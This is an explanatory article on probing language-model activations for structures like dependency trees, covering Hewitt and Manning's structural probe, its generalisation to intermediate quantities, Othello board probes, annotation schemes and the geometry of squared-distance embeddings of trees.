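# Recovering syntax trees and other hard-to-embed concepts from model activations through intermediate quantities

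## The problem and the procedure in outline

Probing is a way to find out what information a neural network carries in its internal numbers. An investigator usually picks a property, such as whether a word is plural, and looks for a simple formula that computes it from those numbers. Such a formula returns a number, so it can't directly produce the grammatical structure of a sentence, which is a tree. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked instead for numbers that determine the tree, then computed the tree from them. The same approach may work for other concepts that a single number cannot represent.

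### Activations, linear features and probes

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes it through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector for every token, a fixed-length list of numbers called an activation. Much of the work on syntax uses BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Its smaller version has twelve layers and 768 numbers in each activation. An activation depends on the surrounding text as well as on the token, so the "bank" of a river and the "bank" that lends money have different vectors. The layer also matters, so investigators commonly repeat the same search at every layer. *Derivational Probing* (2025) is a study of how linguistic information builds up gradually from one layer to the next.

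Syntax trees are defined over words, but a model may split one word into several tokens. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026), a recent application of Hewitt and Manning's method, uses the common solution of averaging the activations of a word's tokens and treating the mean as the word's activation.

The simplest thing to compute from an activation *h* = (*h*₁, …, *h*ₘ) is a weighted sum:

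*f*(*h*) = *a* + *b*₁*h*₁ + … + *b*ₘ*h*ₘ

A quantity that one can read off in this way is called a linear feature. The weights *b*₁, …, *b*ₘ form a vector in the space of activations, and *f* rises when the activation moves in the direction of this vector but stays the same when it moves at right angles to it. This is why people often say that such a quantity "is a direction".

Ordinary numbers fit this form. In *Searching for a model's concepts by their shape*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Kaarel Hänni imagines an image model with a feature for the horizontal position of the main object in a picture. Yes/no properties also fit if another function maps the sum to a value between 0 (no) and 1 (yes). In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye, Klein and colleagues (2022) looked for truth this way, seeking a direction along which "Yes" and "No" answers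 to the same question fall on opposite sides. A concept with several components can fit too. The direction of gravity relative to a picture, another of Hänni's examples, takes three numbers, which three linear features could supply.

A probe is a small model trained to read a quantity from the activations of another model, whose weights stay fixed. To train a probe for a linear feature, one collects inputs for which the right value is known, runs the large model on them, and picks the *a* and the *b*'s that best reproduce the right values. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of the field, lists the need for labels as a limitation because labelling may take a great deal of human work, the concept must be precise enough to label, and a probe can only find what the investigator was already looking for. Burns and colleagues did without labels, but they still had to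 build their data from clear pairs of positive and negative cases.

### Dependency trees

In a dependency tree, the nodes are the words of a sentence, and the edges link each word to its head, the word it depends on. One word, the root, has no head. In "The dog chased a cat yesterday", the root is the verb "chased". Its subject "dog", its object "cat" and the adverb "yesterday" all depend on it, and each article depends on its noun. The five edges are therefore dog–The, chased–dog, chased–cat, cat–a and chased–yesterday.

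```
chased
├── dog
│   └── The
├── cat
│   └── a
└── yesterday
```

Linguists usually also label each edge with the type of relation, such as subject or object. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a complete dependency tree as directed and labelled. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe leaves out the labels. Training and scoring the probe requires a gold tree, the tree that human annotators or a known grammar assign to the sentence.

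Two sets of whole numbers describe such a tree. The tree distance between two words is the number of edges on the path between them, or, in the picture that *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) uses, the number of steps it takes to walk through the tree from one word to the other. The depth of a word is the number of edges between it and the root. The six words of the example form 15 pairs, so there are 15 distances and 6 depths:

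| | dog | chased | a | cat | yesterday | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The** | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| **dog** | | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **chased** | | | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **a** | | | | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| **cat** | | | | | 2 | 1 |
| **yesterday** | | | | | | 1 |

The largest distance is 4, between the two articles. The path runs from "The" up through "dog" to "chased", then down through "cat" to "a". Tree distance differs from linear distance, which is how many places apart two words are in the sentence. "Chased" and "yesterday" are three places apart in the sentence but only one step apart in the tree. "Chased" and "a" are adjacent in the sentence but two steps apart in the tree.

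Anyone with the table can redraw the tree. Exactly five of the distances equal 1, and those five pairs of words are the edges. The distances don't show which word in each pair is the head, as *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020) points out, but the depths do. "Dog" has depth 1 and "The" has depth 2, so "The" depends on "dog".

### Why no single direction gives the tree

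A linear feature takes one activation and returns one continuously varying number, but a syntax tree is not a single number.

Syntax trees are discrete, since two words either have an edge between them or do not. By Cayley's formula, there are *n*ⁿ⁻² ways to join *n* distinct points into a tree, so six words have 1,296 possible unrooted trees. Any numbering of these trees from 1 to 1,296 would be arbitrary. Tree 700 would not lie grammatically between trees 699 and 701, so there would be no reason to expect a model's activations to vary smoothly along the list, or to contain a direction that gives the number.

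The list would also work only for six-word sentences. A ten-word sentence has a hundred million possible trees. A twenty-word sentence has nineteen edges, compared with five in the example, but a linear feature returns a single number however long the sentence is.

Trees also can't be added or averaged the way vectors can. Suppose an annotator is unsure about "yesterday" and draws one tree in which it depends on "chased" and another in which it depends on "cat". Averaging the two drawings gives "yesterday" half an edge to each word, and the result is not a tree. The distances between words, however, can be averaged. The distance from "yesterday" to "chased" is 1 in one tree and 2 in the other, so the mean is 1.5. No tree has two words 1.5 steps apart, but a probe can return 1.5, and a rule for rebuilding trees can be made to handle it.

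Finally, the tree describes the whole sentence, because it consists of relations among the words. At any one layer, the example has six activations, one for each word. A probe applied to one activation at a time could at best recover one word's part of the tree.

A network may still store a tree, but the usual search for single directions will not find it. Goodfire, an interpretability company, similarly criticizes sparse autoencoders and transcoders, two popular tools that automatically split activations into large numbers of directions. These tools look only for straight lines, whereas many concepts seem to take curved shapes in several dimensions. Goodfire grants that the tools have achieved quite a lot with the straight-line assumption. The problem also extends beyond syntax. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* lists family trees and road networks, neither of which is a number,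 among the world's many structured relations.

### The procedure and where it comes from

The way out is to split the work between the activations and a fixed rule. Call the target concept *c*. Find quantities *q*₁, …, *q*ₙ, each of a sort that vectors can carry, and a rule *r* such that

*c* = *r*(*q*₁, …, *q*ₙ)

The procedure searches the activations for intermediate quantities, the *q*'s, and then applies a reconstruction rule, *r*, to the results.

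In the example, *c* is the tree and there are 21 intermediate quantities, the 15 distances and the 6 depths. If the probe returned them exactly, the rule would be to draw an edge between every two words at distance 1 and make the deeper word of each pair the dependent. Real probes return values like 1.3 and 0.8, so in practice the rule joins all the words by the set of edges with the least total length, the minimum spanning tree. Both rules are the same for every sentence and contain no grammar. If the resulting tree is grammatically right, the grammar must have been in the measured quantities, which depend only on the activations and what the probe learned in training. Much of the later argument over structural probes concerns how to distinguish these two sources.

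Hewitt and Manning did this for syntax in 2019. Hänni later described the general procedure in a post he wrote on behalf of a team with Georgios Kaklamanos, Kay Kozaronek, Walter Laurito, June Ku and Alex Mennen. The post came out of the Winter 2022 cohort of SERI MATS, a training programme for AI alignment research, and dates from December 2022 at the earliest, since it builds on the paper by Burns and colleagues. It mainly proposes searching for concepts without labels, by writing down relations that a concept must satisfy and looking for features that satisfy them. The procedure covered here is the last in the post's list of steps, a fallback for when the relations are hard to write down for the concept itself or the concept lives in a space that "does not neatly embed" into the real numbers. Hänni uses syntax trees as his example of such a concept and the 2019 structural probe as his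 example of the procedure.

Hänni warns at the start of the post that his team had run none of the experiments it suggests, apart from those that already existed, and that the framework might lead to nothing in practice. The post therefore adds no evidence for the procedure beyond the earlier work on syntax, but it does show that the structural probe was an instance of a more general procedure.

Hänni also asks what the search in the 2019 method finds. The structural probe applies one linear map to the activation of every word, computes the distances between the mapped vectors, and derives the tree from those distances. Rotating all the mapped vectors together leaves every distance unchanged, so the tree does not determine the vectors. Hänni therefore suggests that the vectors are the real object of the search, and calls the search semi-supervised because the training data specify the distances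 between the vectors but not the vectors themselves. He even considers calling the whole set of vectors a "generalized" syntax tree, from which one computes the ordinary one. This choice of terms does not change the computation, but it affects what one may claim afterwards, since a model could hold the vectors without ever computing the tree.

### What one gains from it

Hewitt and Manning objected that earlier methods did not test whether a model represents entire syntax trees. A probe for parts of speech, or for whether a noun is the subject, can succeed on a model that represents only parts of the structure. A probe that gets all 15 distances right, however, has recovered the whole tree. From their results on BERT and ELMo, another 2018 language model, they drew the strong conclusion that entire syntax trees are implicit in the geometry of the models' vectors.

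It is reasonable to look for syntax trees in a model trained to predict words. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt's own account of the work, gives the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food". The words "the store was out of food" appear consecutively, but it is the chef who is out of food. A model that treated those words as a clause would predict that the chef tries another store next, when the chef is much more likely to return to the restaurant with fresh ingredients. In the syntax tree, "chef" is one step from "was" and "store" is four steps away, so a model with access to tree distances would have the information it needs to predict the right continuation.

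One could study this through the model's behavior alone. Linzen and colleagues did so in 2016, when they tested whether language models prefer the verb form that agrees with the subject over the form that agrees with some other noun. Hewitt counts such tests as observational evidence. They require no theory of how the model picks the verb, but for the same reason they do not reveal where or in what form it stores the information. A probe provides what he calls constructive evidence. The investigator proposes a specific way the model might encode the structure, and if the probe works, it supports that hypothesis and can be used to read the structure of each sentence out of the model.

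Hewitt cautions that a successful probe shows only that the model encodes the structure in a form the probe can extract, which leaves open whether the model has learned the structure. Hänni admits a related gap in his definition of a feature, which covers anything that a simple map can compute from the activations. This definition doesn't capture the idea that features are the units in which the model itself computes, since a tree can be recoverable from the activations without affecting what the model does next.

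The researcher first chooses the intermediate quantities, then works out which geometry can represent them, because distances in a tree and distances in ordinary space obey different rules. The next steps are to fit a probe to the activations and rebuild the tree from its measurements, which are never quite exact. Without annotated trees, the search has to rely on other constraints, and structures other than syntax need their own quantities and rules. After recovering a structure, the researcher still has to check whether it came from the model or from the probe's training, and whether the model uses it.

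## Choosing the intermediate quantities

Many sets of quantities other than distances and depths also determine a tree, but most would be hopeless to look for in a network. A poor choice can also make a model seem to lack a structure it contains, as happened in early work on models that play the board game Othello.

### Four conditions

The quantities must determine the concept, and depths alone don't determine a tree. In "The dog chased a cat yesterday", the three words at depth 1 ("dog", "cat" and "yesterday") must depend on "chased", but each of the two articles, at depth 2, could depend on any of those three, so nine trees share the same depths. Word order can rule some out. In most English sentences, a word and everything below it in the tree form one unbroken stretch of text. Linguists call this property projectivity, and only the correct tree of the nine has it. But in "She gave dogs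 big bones", "big" has depth 2 and stands between two words of depth 1, so even a projective tree could attach it to either. Depth is still easy to find. Hewitt and Manning's depth probe identified the root in about 90% of test sentences on the larger version of BERT.

Each quantity must also be a number or a vector for one token or a pair of tokens, so that a probe can compute it from those tokens' activations. The formula chased(dog(The), cat(a), yesterday) determines the tree, but it is a string of symbols that describes the whole sentence and gets longer as the sentence does. A probe can compute the distance between two words in the tree from their two activations, using the same map for every pair in a sentence of any length.

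Small errors in the intermediate quantities should do little harm. Giving each word a decimal address would determine the tree with only one number per word, but small errors could change the result. The address would be 0 for "chased", 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for its dependents from left to right, 0.11 for "The" (below "dog") and 0.21 for "a" (below "cat"). Each level of the tree adds a digit, so at the sixth level an error of a millionth changes the result, and no probe reads activations that precisely. Distances between words in the tree tolerate much larger errors. Words that share an edge are 1 apart and all other pairs are at least 2 apart, so if every error stays below 0.5, the predicted distance is shorter for every true edge than for any other pair, and the minimum spanning tree is correct.

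Finally, the quantities should be useful for the model's predictions. The colours of the discs on an Othello board fail this condition for a model that predicts moves. Tree distances meet it because a verb is closer in the tree to its subject than to the nouns between them, as in the sentence about the chef and the store. Hewitt and Manning note that this closeness could explain how a model produces a verb form that agrees with the subject.

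### Candidates for syntax

At least five kinds of quantity are plausible for the structure of a sentence. They differ in how much of the tree they preserve.

| Quantity | Where a probe reads it | How to rebuild the tree | What goes missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree distance: one number per pair of words | Activations of the two words | Join all words at the least total length | Direction of edges, type of relation |
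| Depth: one number per word | Activation of the word | No general rule; depths give the root and the level of each word | Which word one level up is the head |
| Existence of an edge: yes or no per pair | Attention values between the two words, or their activations | Join all words through the highest-scoring pairs | Direction, type, distances between unlinked words |
| Split score: one number per gap between neighbouring words | Activations on either side of the gap | Cut at the highest score, then cut each part the same way | Heads; the result is a phrase-structure tree |
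| Next action of a parser: one choice per step | Activations of the two words the parser is considering | Carry out the actions in order | Type of relation, non-projective trees |

**Edges.** The most direct choice is whether each pair of words shares an edge. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif et al., 2019) predicts this from BERT's attention values instead of its activations. BERT uses attention to move information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads (unrelated to the heads in a dependency tree), and each head computes a number for every ordered pair of tokens that controls how much one token contributes to the other's new activation. The smaller BERT has 12 attention heads in each of its 12 layers, so there are 144 numbers per pair. Coenen and colleagues put these into one vector and trained a linear classifier on it, using sentences from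 the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text with hand-drawn trees. The classifier correctly predicted whether two words shared an edge in 85.8% of cases. A second linear classifier, which saw only pairs that shared an edge, picked the right type of relation out of 30 in 71.9% of cases.

The 85.8% accuracy was measured on data in which half of the pairs were true edges, so it doesn't show how accurately the classifier would recover a whole tree. In a sentence of twenty words, only 19 of the 190 pairs are true edges. If the classifier erred equally often on both kinds of pair, it would accept about 16 of the 19 true edges and about 24 of the 171 other pairs, so most of the edges it drew would be wrong. Joining the words into a single tree by their scores would discard many of the wrong edges, but the accuracy of that tree would be a separate measurement. Coenen and colleagues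 wanted to know whether the attention values contain syntactic information in a simple form, and a linear classifier well above 50% is good evidence that they do.

**Splits.** Some linguists prefer phrase-structure trees, which divide a sentence into phrases and each phrase into smaller ones. Here a score for each gap between neighbouring words is enough. The example sentence has five gaps, and one could score them as follows:

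The (1) dog (4) chased (2) a (1) cat (3) yesterday

Cutting at the highest score separates "The dog" from "chased a cat yesterday". The next cut removes "yesterday", and the third separates "chased" from "a cat". Five numbers suffice because there are only 42 ways to divide six words by repeated cuts in two, and only the order of the scores matters. But the scores don't identify "cat" as the head of "a cat", so a dependency tree would need further information. Peters and colleagues extracted phrase-structure trees from model states in 2018, but Hewitt and Manning thought that probe was too complex to support a concrete hypothesis about how the model encodes the trees.

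**Parser states.** Distances have a particular weakness in models that read from left to right, such as GPT-2, because these models compute each activation from the words so far and cannot revise it when more words arrive. In *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022) first applied the structural probe to GPT-2, and it worked surprisingly well. On the largest GPT-2, the correlation between measured and true distances was 0.85, the same as for the smaller BERT.

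They then looked at sentences that begin "Even though the band left the party". Here "the party" may be what the band left or the subject of a new clause, as in "Even though the band left the party went on". The tree rebuilt from the opening words had an edge between "left" and "party". Once "went" was added, its activation was closer to that of "party" than the activation of "left" was, so the minimum spanning tree dropped the old edge even though the earlier activations had not changed.

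Eisape and colleagues saw two problems with using distances for this. A spanning tree joins all the words it is given, so it cannot represent a word that has no head yet. And GPT-2 seemed to represent both readings until the word that decided between them, whereas a set of distances yields one tree and no probabilities. They turned instead to the state of an incremental parser, a program that builds a tree while it reads. The parser keeps a stack of partial trees and has three possible actions. It can move the next word onto the stack, or link the top two items with an edge in either direction. After a link, the dependent is no longer a separate item on the stack.

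For the example sentence, the parser reads "The" and "dog" and makes "The" a dependent of "dog". It then reads "chased" and makes "dog" a dependent of "chased". Next it reads "a" and "cat", links them, and links "cat" to "chased". It then reads "yesterday" and links it to "chased". The last action links "chased" to an artificial root, for a total of twelve actions. The sequence determines the tree, including the direction of every edge, and any initial part of the sequence describes an unfinished tree.

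Eisape and colleagues compared three probes that predict the next action. The first computed it from the distances and depths of the structural probe. The second passed the activations of the top two words on the stack through a small neural network. The third had no stack and used all the earlier words. The neural network with a stack parsed best. The probe without a stack predicted individual actions better but rebuilt worse trees. Eisape and colleagues concluded that GPT-2's syntax may be based on a stack but not necessarily on geometry.

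The comparison is inconclusive because a neural network can learn more from its training data than a linear map can, so it might win even if the model's own encoding were geometric. Eisape and colleagues list what counts as a probe among the limits of their work. The stack is also in the parsing program rather than in GPT-2, since the program decides which two words the probe sees. Their tests of the probe on GPT-2's behaviour are better evidence, but they address whether a model uses its parser states, not which quantity is easiest to read. The method also excludes sentences with non-projective trees, which this parser cannot build.

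Parser actions also work as an intermediate quantity without the parser. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reused the neural-network probe on Pythia-70m, a very small language model, and treated the three actions as answers about a pair of words: an edge in one direction, an edge in the other, or no edge.

### Fifteen numbers for five edges

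There are far more distances than are needed to specify the tree. The example has 15 distances but only five edges, and once the edges are known, the other ten distances can be found by counting steps along them. A sentence of twenty words has 190 distances and 19 edges. If each of the 15 distances in the example could be any whole number from 1 to 5, there would be more than 30 billion possible tables, of which only 6⁴ = 1,296 describe a tree.

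Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, state that undirected trees and tables of tree distances match one-to-one, and note that the order of the distances is enough to rebuild the tree. Even replacing each distance with "near" for pairs joined by an edge and "far" for all other pairs keeps enough information to rebuild it.

Some of the redundancy is useful. The two articles in the example are four steps apart, and a probe could return 2.5 or 9 for them without changing the spanning tree. An error in a short distance can change the tree, but changing a single distance replaces at most one edge of the minimum spanning tree. In a parser, by contrast, a wrong early action can remove a word from the stack before the parser has reached its dependents. Eisape and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping up to ten candidate parses at a time.

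The redundancy is a disadvantage in training, because the probe is trained to fit all 190 distances when 19 edges would be enough. Hall Maudslay and colleagues measured this by training the same kind of linear map in two ways. They trained one, the structural probe, to fit all the distances, and the other, which they call a parser, only to give the true tree the smallest total length. They scored both by the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), the share of gold edges that the rebuilt tree contains. On a multilingual BERT, the parser had the higher UUAS in seven of nine languages, with a lead of 11.1 percentage points in English. The structural probe's predicted distances correlated more strongly with the true distances in all nine. That advantage disappeared when the researchers rebuilt a tree from each set of predictions and counted distances along it. The correlation was then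 higher for the parser, by an average of 0.0006.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues conclude that syntactic probes should look more like ordinary parsers unless someone can justify the extra measure. Hewitt and Manning had already answered a similar objection from their reviewers, who suggested probing for each word's head instead. They replied that a more powerful probe would almost certainly parse better, but they wanted to test an "extremely strict notion" of syntactic knowledge, in which the geometry of the whole space encodes the distance between every pair of words. Both positions are reasonable for different goals. Training on the edges is better for recovering as many correct edges as possible. However, a high UUAS from such a probe is little evidence that words several steps apart also have the right distances, which is what Hewitt and Manning claimed.

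### The board in an Othello model

The effect of the choice is clearest outside language, where the target concept is not in dispute. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million randomly generated games. The model received only the list of moves, not the board or the rules. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time.

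Li and colleagues tested whether the model represented the position on the board. The obvious intermediate quantities are the contents of the 64 squares, each of them black, white or empty, which together give the full position. Linear probes for these quantities erred on at least 20.4% of squares, compared with 26.7% on an untrained network with random weights. A probe with one hidden layer, which can compute nonlinear functions, erred on only 1.7%. The researchers concluded that the model represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

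*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same model but labelled each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of as black or white. With these labels, linear probes were wrong on as few as 0.4% of squares, fewer than the nonlinear probes for colour.

| Labels | Probe | Lowest error, Li and colleagues | Lowest error, Nanda and colleagues |
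|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | not tested | 0.4% |

A little algebra explains the gap. For a square with a disc on it, let *m* be +1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let *t* be +1 if it is black's turn and −1 if it is white's. Let the colour be +1 for black and −1 for white. Then

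colour = *m* × *t*

because a disc of mine is black exactly when I am playing black. Suppose the activations contain both *m* and *t* as linear features. A linear probe can then form any weighted sum *a* + *bm* + *ct*, but no such sum gives the product. Setting *m* and *t* both to +1 and then both to −1 yields two outputs that add up to 2*a*. So do the two cases where *m* and *t* have opposite signs. The colours, however, add up to +2 in the first two cases and −2 in the others. A nonlinear probe can compute the product, which is why the hidden layer helped so much.

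The error rates fit this account. About 47% of squares are occupied on average, and a linear probe can detect which ones, since that depends only on whether someone has played there. A probe that always recognised empty squares and guessed the colour of the rest at random would be wrong on about 23.5% of squares. The linear colour probes had a similar error rate, so they had learned which squares were occupied but almost nothing about the colour of the pieces on them.

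Representing discs as "mine" and "yours" also makes sense because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both players, whereas it needs two versions in terms of black and white. Nanda and colleagues admit that this is sensible only "in hindsight", and take the case as a warning against projecting human preconceptions onto a model. They add that whether a representation counts as linear can depend on the choice of quantity. If a neuron carried the square of a distance, one could call it a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. The same choice arises with the structural probe, which uses squared distances for reasons related to the geometry of trees.

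Later work suggests that the model has no second linear copy of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) trained a probe for each square, with 99.4% accuracy, then removed the directions these probes used from the activations and trained new probes on what was left. The new probes were 33% accurate, which is chance for three options. Using separate probes for the 64 squares ignores that "mine" means the same thing on every square. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) therefore treats squares and colours as separate concepts and combines them with a tensor product, which multiplies a vector for the square by a vector for its colour.

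A quantity that fits the activations well may still have no effect on the model's output. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found a linear representation of the board even in a single-layer Othello model. Changing this representation had the expected effect on the next move in a four-layer model but not in the single-layer one. A quantity is a better candidate if computing it would help the model, but only an experiment on the model can show that the quantity affects its output.

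### Which tree is the right one

Syntax has no single correct set of distances, because linguists disagree about the trees themselves. The gold distances depend on the annotation scheme, so choosing them also means choosing a theory of grammar. In "The dog has chased the cat from the room", Universal Dependencies (UD) links "chased" directly to "room" and attaches "from" to "room". Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) instead links "chased" to "from" and "from" to "room". The distance between "chased" and "room" is therefore 1 in UD and 2 in SUD. The root also changes from "chased" in UD to "has" in SUD.

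*Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* compared the two schemes by fitting structural probes to BERT and ELMo in 13 languages. It scored the probes by unlabelled attachment score, the share of words that the rebuilt tree attaches to the right head. UD scored 3 points higher at BERT's seventh layer, and 4 points higher when the probe used a weighted average of all layers. UD led by more than 10 points in Italian and Japanese in the best-performing layers. The other scheme scored higher in some layers for Basque, Turkish and, to a lesser extent, Finnish.

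Full parsers attached 89.9% of words correctly for UD and 89.6% for SUD, a difference that was not statistically significant, so SUD trees are not simply harder to learn. Cutting every collection of trees to the size of the smallest barely changed the gap between the schemes.

Tree height does predict the gap between UD and SUD. SUD puts function words such as "from" between content words, which makes its trees taller. The longest path down from the root averages 5.91 edges in SUD, compared with 4.20 in UD. Across languages, this extra height correlates at 0.82 with UD's lead. Turkish marks many relations with word endings instead of separate words, so its trees are barely taller under SUD, and UD has little advantage there.

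This makes it hard to say whether the preference for UD comes from the models or from the probe. If BERT organises sentences around content words, UD should fit better. But a probe that has to reproduce large distances and depths may also do worse on tall trees, whatever the model contains. The ordinary parsers, which had no such difficulty, did not do clearly better with either scheme. Testing both schemes with a probe that reads only edges would help separate the two explanations.

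Linguists disagree about whether a preposition or its noun is the head of a phrase, and some hold that the article is the head of "a cat". Training a probe to predict each word's head requires choosing one of these analyses. Hewitt and Manning saw predicting tree distances instead as a partial solution. They argue that a model's representation can differ from the chosen analysis on these points and still encode roughly the same overall structure.

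Using distances reduces the effect of the annotation scheme but does not remove it. If "a" in the example sentence becomes the head of "cat" and itself depends on "chased", two of the six words change heads, and eight of the 15 distances change by one step each. A model that followed this second analysis would therefore still score well on the correlation of distances, but it would get one of the five edges wrong when scored against the first analysis. Where a scheme treats function words differently throughout, these small shifts accumulate, which is consistent with the gap between UD and SUD.

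### More than the tree

Even with the scheme settled, the distances that a probe measures differ slightly from the distances in the tree. "The dog chased a cat yesterday" and "A boy read the book quietly" have trees of the same shape, so their gold distance tables are identical. A probe will return somewhat different distances for the two sentences because their activations differ. Hänni points out that nobody could work out the structural probe's fitted distances from the tree alone.

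Some of the variation is systematic. Coenen and colleagues applied the structural probe to the larger BERT model and averaged the squared length of the edges for each type of relation. The averages ranged from about 1.2 for relations such as that between a verb and its particle ("up" in "give up") to about 2.5 for relations such as that between a passive verb and its auxiliary, although all of them should equal 1. Coenen and colleagues suggest that BERT's representation of syntax has a quantitative side that ordinary dependency grammar lacks. The differences could also mean that a single linear map fits some relations worse than others, and the averages alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

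Either way, the measured quantities contain information that the reconstruction rule discards. This supports Hänni's suggestion that the mapped word vectors are the real target. The vectors also meet the condition that a quantity should belong to a token, and they do so more simply than the distances. A model that stored the twenty vectors for a twenty-word sentence would not have to store any of the 190 pairwise distances.

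## Which geometry can hold a tree

The structural probe assigns each word a point in space and compares the distances between points with the distances in the tree. It can succeed fully only if some arrangement of points reproduces the tree distances. No such arrangement exists with ordinary distance, even for "The dog chased a cat yesterday", but one always exists with squared distance and is simple enough to write out by hand.

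### Ordinary distance

In the example, "dog", "cat" and "yesterday" are each 1 step from "chased" and 2 steps from one another. Points in ordinary space can't have exactly these distances. If they did, going from "dog" to "cat" through "chased" would cover 1 + 1 = 2, the same as going directly. That is possible only if "chased" is on the straight line between them, exactly halfway. By the same reasoning, "chased" would have to be halfway between "dog" and "yesterday". But only one point is directly opposite "dog" at the same distance from "chased", so "cat" and "yesterday" would both have to be there, 0 apart instead of 2.

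Adding dimensions doesn't help, because the proof holds in any number of them. Coenen and colleagues give this proof for a root with three children and conclude that only chains fit, meaning trees in which no word has more than two neighbours. In "The big dog barked", the word "dog" has three neighbours ("the", "big" and "barked"), so the sentence's tree doesn't fit.

An approximate fit is still possible. If the three dependents stay 1 away from "chased" and spread out evenly, they are about 1.73 apart. That is more than 1, so the minimum spanning tree still joins each of them to "chased". But a probe trained to match unsquared distances would get some distances wrong in almost every sentence, even if the model stored the trees perfectly.

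### Squared distance

A squared-distance embedding places words so that the squared distance between any two equals their distance in the tree. Coenen and colleagues call it a Pythagorean embedding and prove that every tree with *n* nodes has one in *n* − 1 dimensions. The construction puts the root at the origin and gives each edge its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. It then places every other word one unit from its head, in the direction of the edge between them.

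The example has five edges, so it needs five perpendicular directions of length 1, written *e*₁ to *e*₅:

| Word | Position | Coordinates | Squared length | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chased | 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| dog | *e*₁ | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| cat | *e*₂ | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| yesterday | *e*₃ | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| The | *e*₁ + *e*₄ | (1, 0, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
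| a | *e*₂ + *e*₅ | (0, 1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 |

"Dog" and "cat" differ by *e*₁ − *e*₂, whose squared length is 1 + 1 = 2. "The" and "yesterday" differ by *e*₁ + *e*₄ − *e*₃, whose squared length is 3. The two articles differ by *e*₁ + *e*₄ − *e*₂ − *e*₅, whose squared length is 4. These squared lengths equal the distances between the words in the tree.

The proof adds one word at a time. A tree with a single word needs no distances, so the claim holds there. Now suppose it holds for some tree, and add a new word *c* below a word *p*, one unit away in an unused direction *e*. For any word *v* already in the tree, the step from *v* to *c* consists of the step from *v* to *p* followed by *e*. These two are at right angles, so by Pythagoras's theorem

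‖*c* − *v*‖² = ‖*p* − *v*‖² + 1

The first term on the right is the tree distance from *p* to *v*. Every path from *c* goes first to *p*, so the sum is the tree distance from *c* to *v*. The claim therefore also holds for the larger tree.

The squared length of each vector equals the word's depth, because depth is the tree distance to the root and the root is at the origin. One set of points therefore gives all 21 intermediate quantities of the example. This works only if the root is at the origin, since moving all six points together changes the lengths but not the distances. Hewitt and Manning fitted separate maps for distance and depth. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces*, tried a single map for both, which would lose no accuracy in the ideal arrangement. On the seventh layer of the smaller BERT, however, the UUAS fell from 79.8 to 73.8 and the share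 of correctly identified roots from 88.0% to 83.3%.

Kádár, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Dependency parsing with structure preserving embeddings*, proved that squared distances between points can match the distances in a tree only if every edge is perpendicular to every other. Take a word *c* without dependents, its head *p* and any other word *v*. If *d* is the tree distance from *p* to *v*, the triangle joining the three words has squared side lengths 1, *d* and *d* + 1, so it has a right angle at *p*. The edge from *p* to *c* is therefore perpendicular to the line from *p* to every other word, and hence to every other edge. Two squared-distance embeddings of the same tree can differ only by a shift, a rotation or a reflection, so a perfect fit would determine the shape of the whole arrangement.

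### How many dimensions

A tree of *n* words has *n* − 1 edges, which must all be perpendicular, so an exact embedding needs *n* − 1 dimensions and no more. A map into 64 dimensions can exactly represent trees of up to 65 words, and the smaller BERT's 768 dimensions could represent trees of up to 769. Sixty-four dimensions are enough for nearly every sentence, since sentences of more than 50 words are so rare in the test data that Hewitt and Manning left them out of their correlations.

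Their probe also stopped improving at around 64 or 128 dimensions, but the theorem doesn't explain that number. A twenty-word sentence needs only 19 dimensions, but different sentences could use different dimensions. The probe has to use the same linear map for every sentence, and the theorem gives no bound on how many dimensions that takes.

Another kind of distance needs much less room. All the coordinates in the table are 0 or 1, so squaring a difference between them changes nothing except its sign. One can therefore add up the absolute differences instead, and the result is again the tree distance. This is called city-block distance, because it measures a walk along a grid of streets. Kádár and colleagues cite a proof that *m* dimensions can hold any tree with at most 2*m* leaves under this distance, however many words it has. The leaves of the example, the words with only one neighbour,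 are "The", "a" and "yesterday", so a flat sheet of paper will do:

| chased | dog | The | cat | a | yesterday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−2, 0) | (0, 1) |

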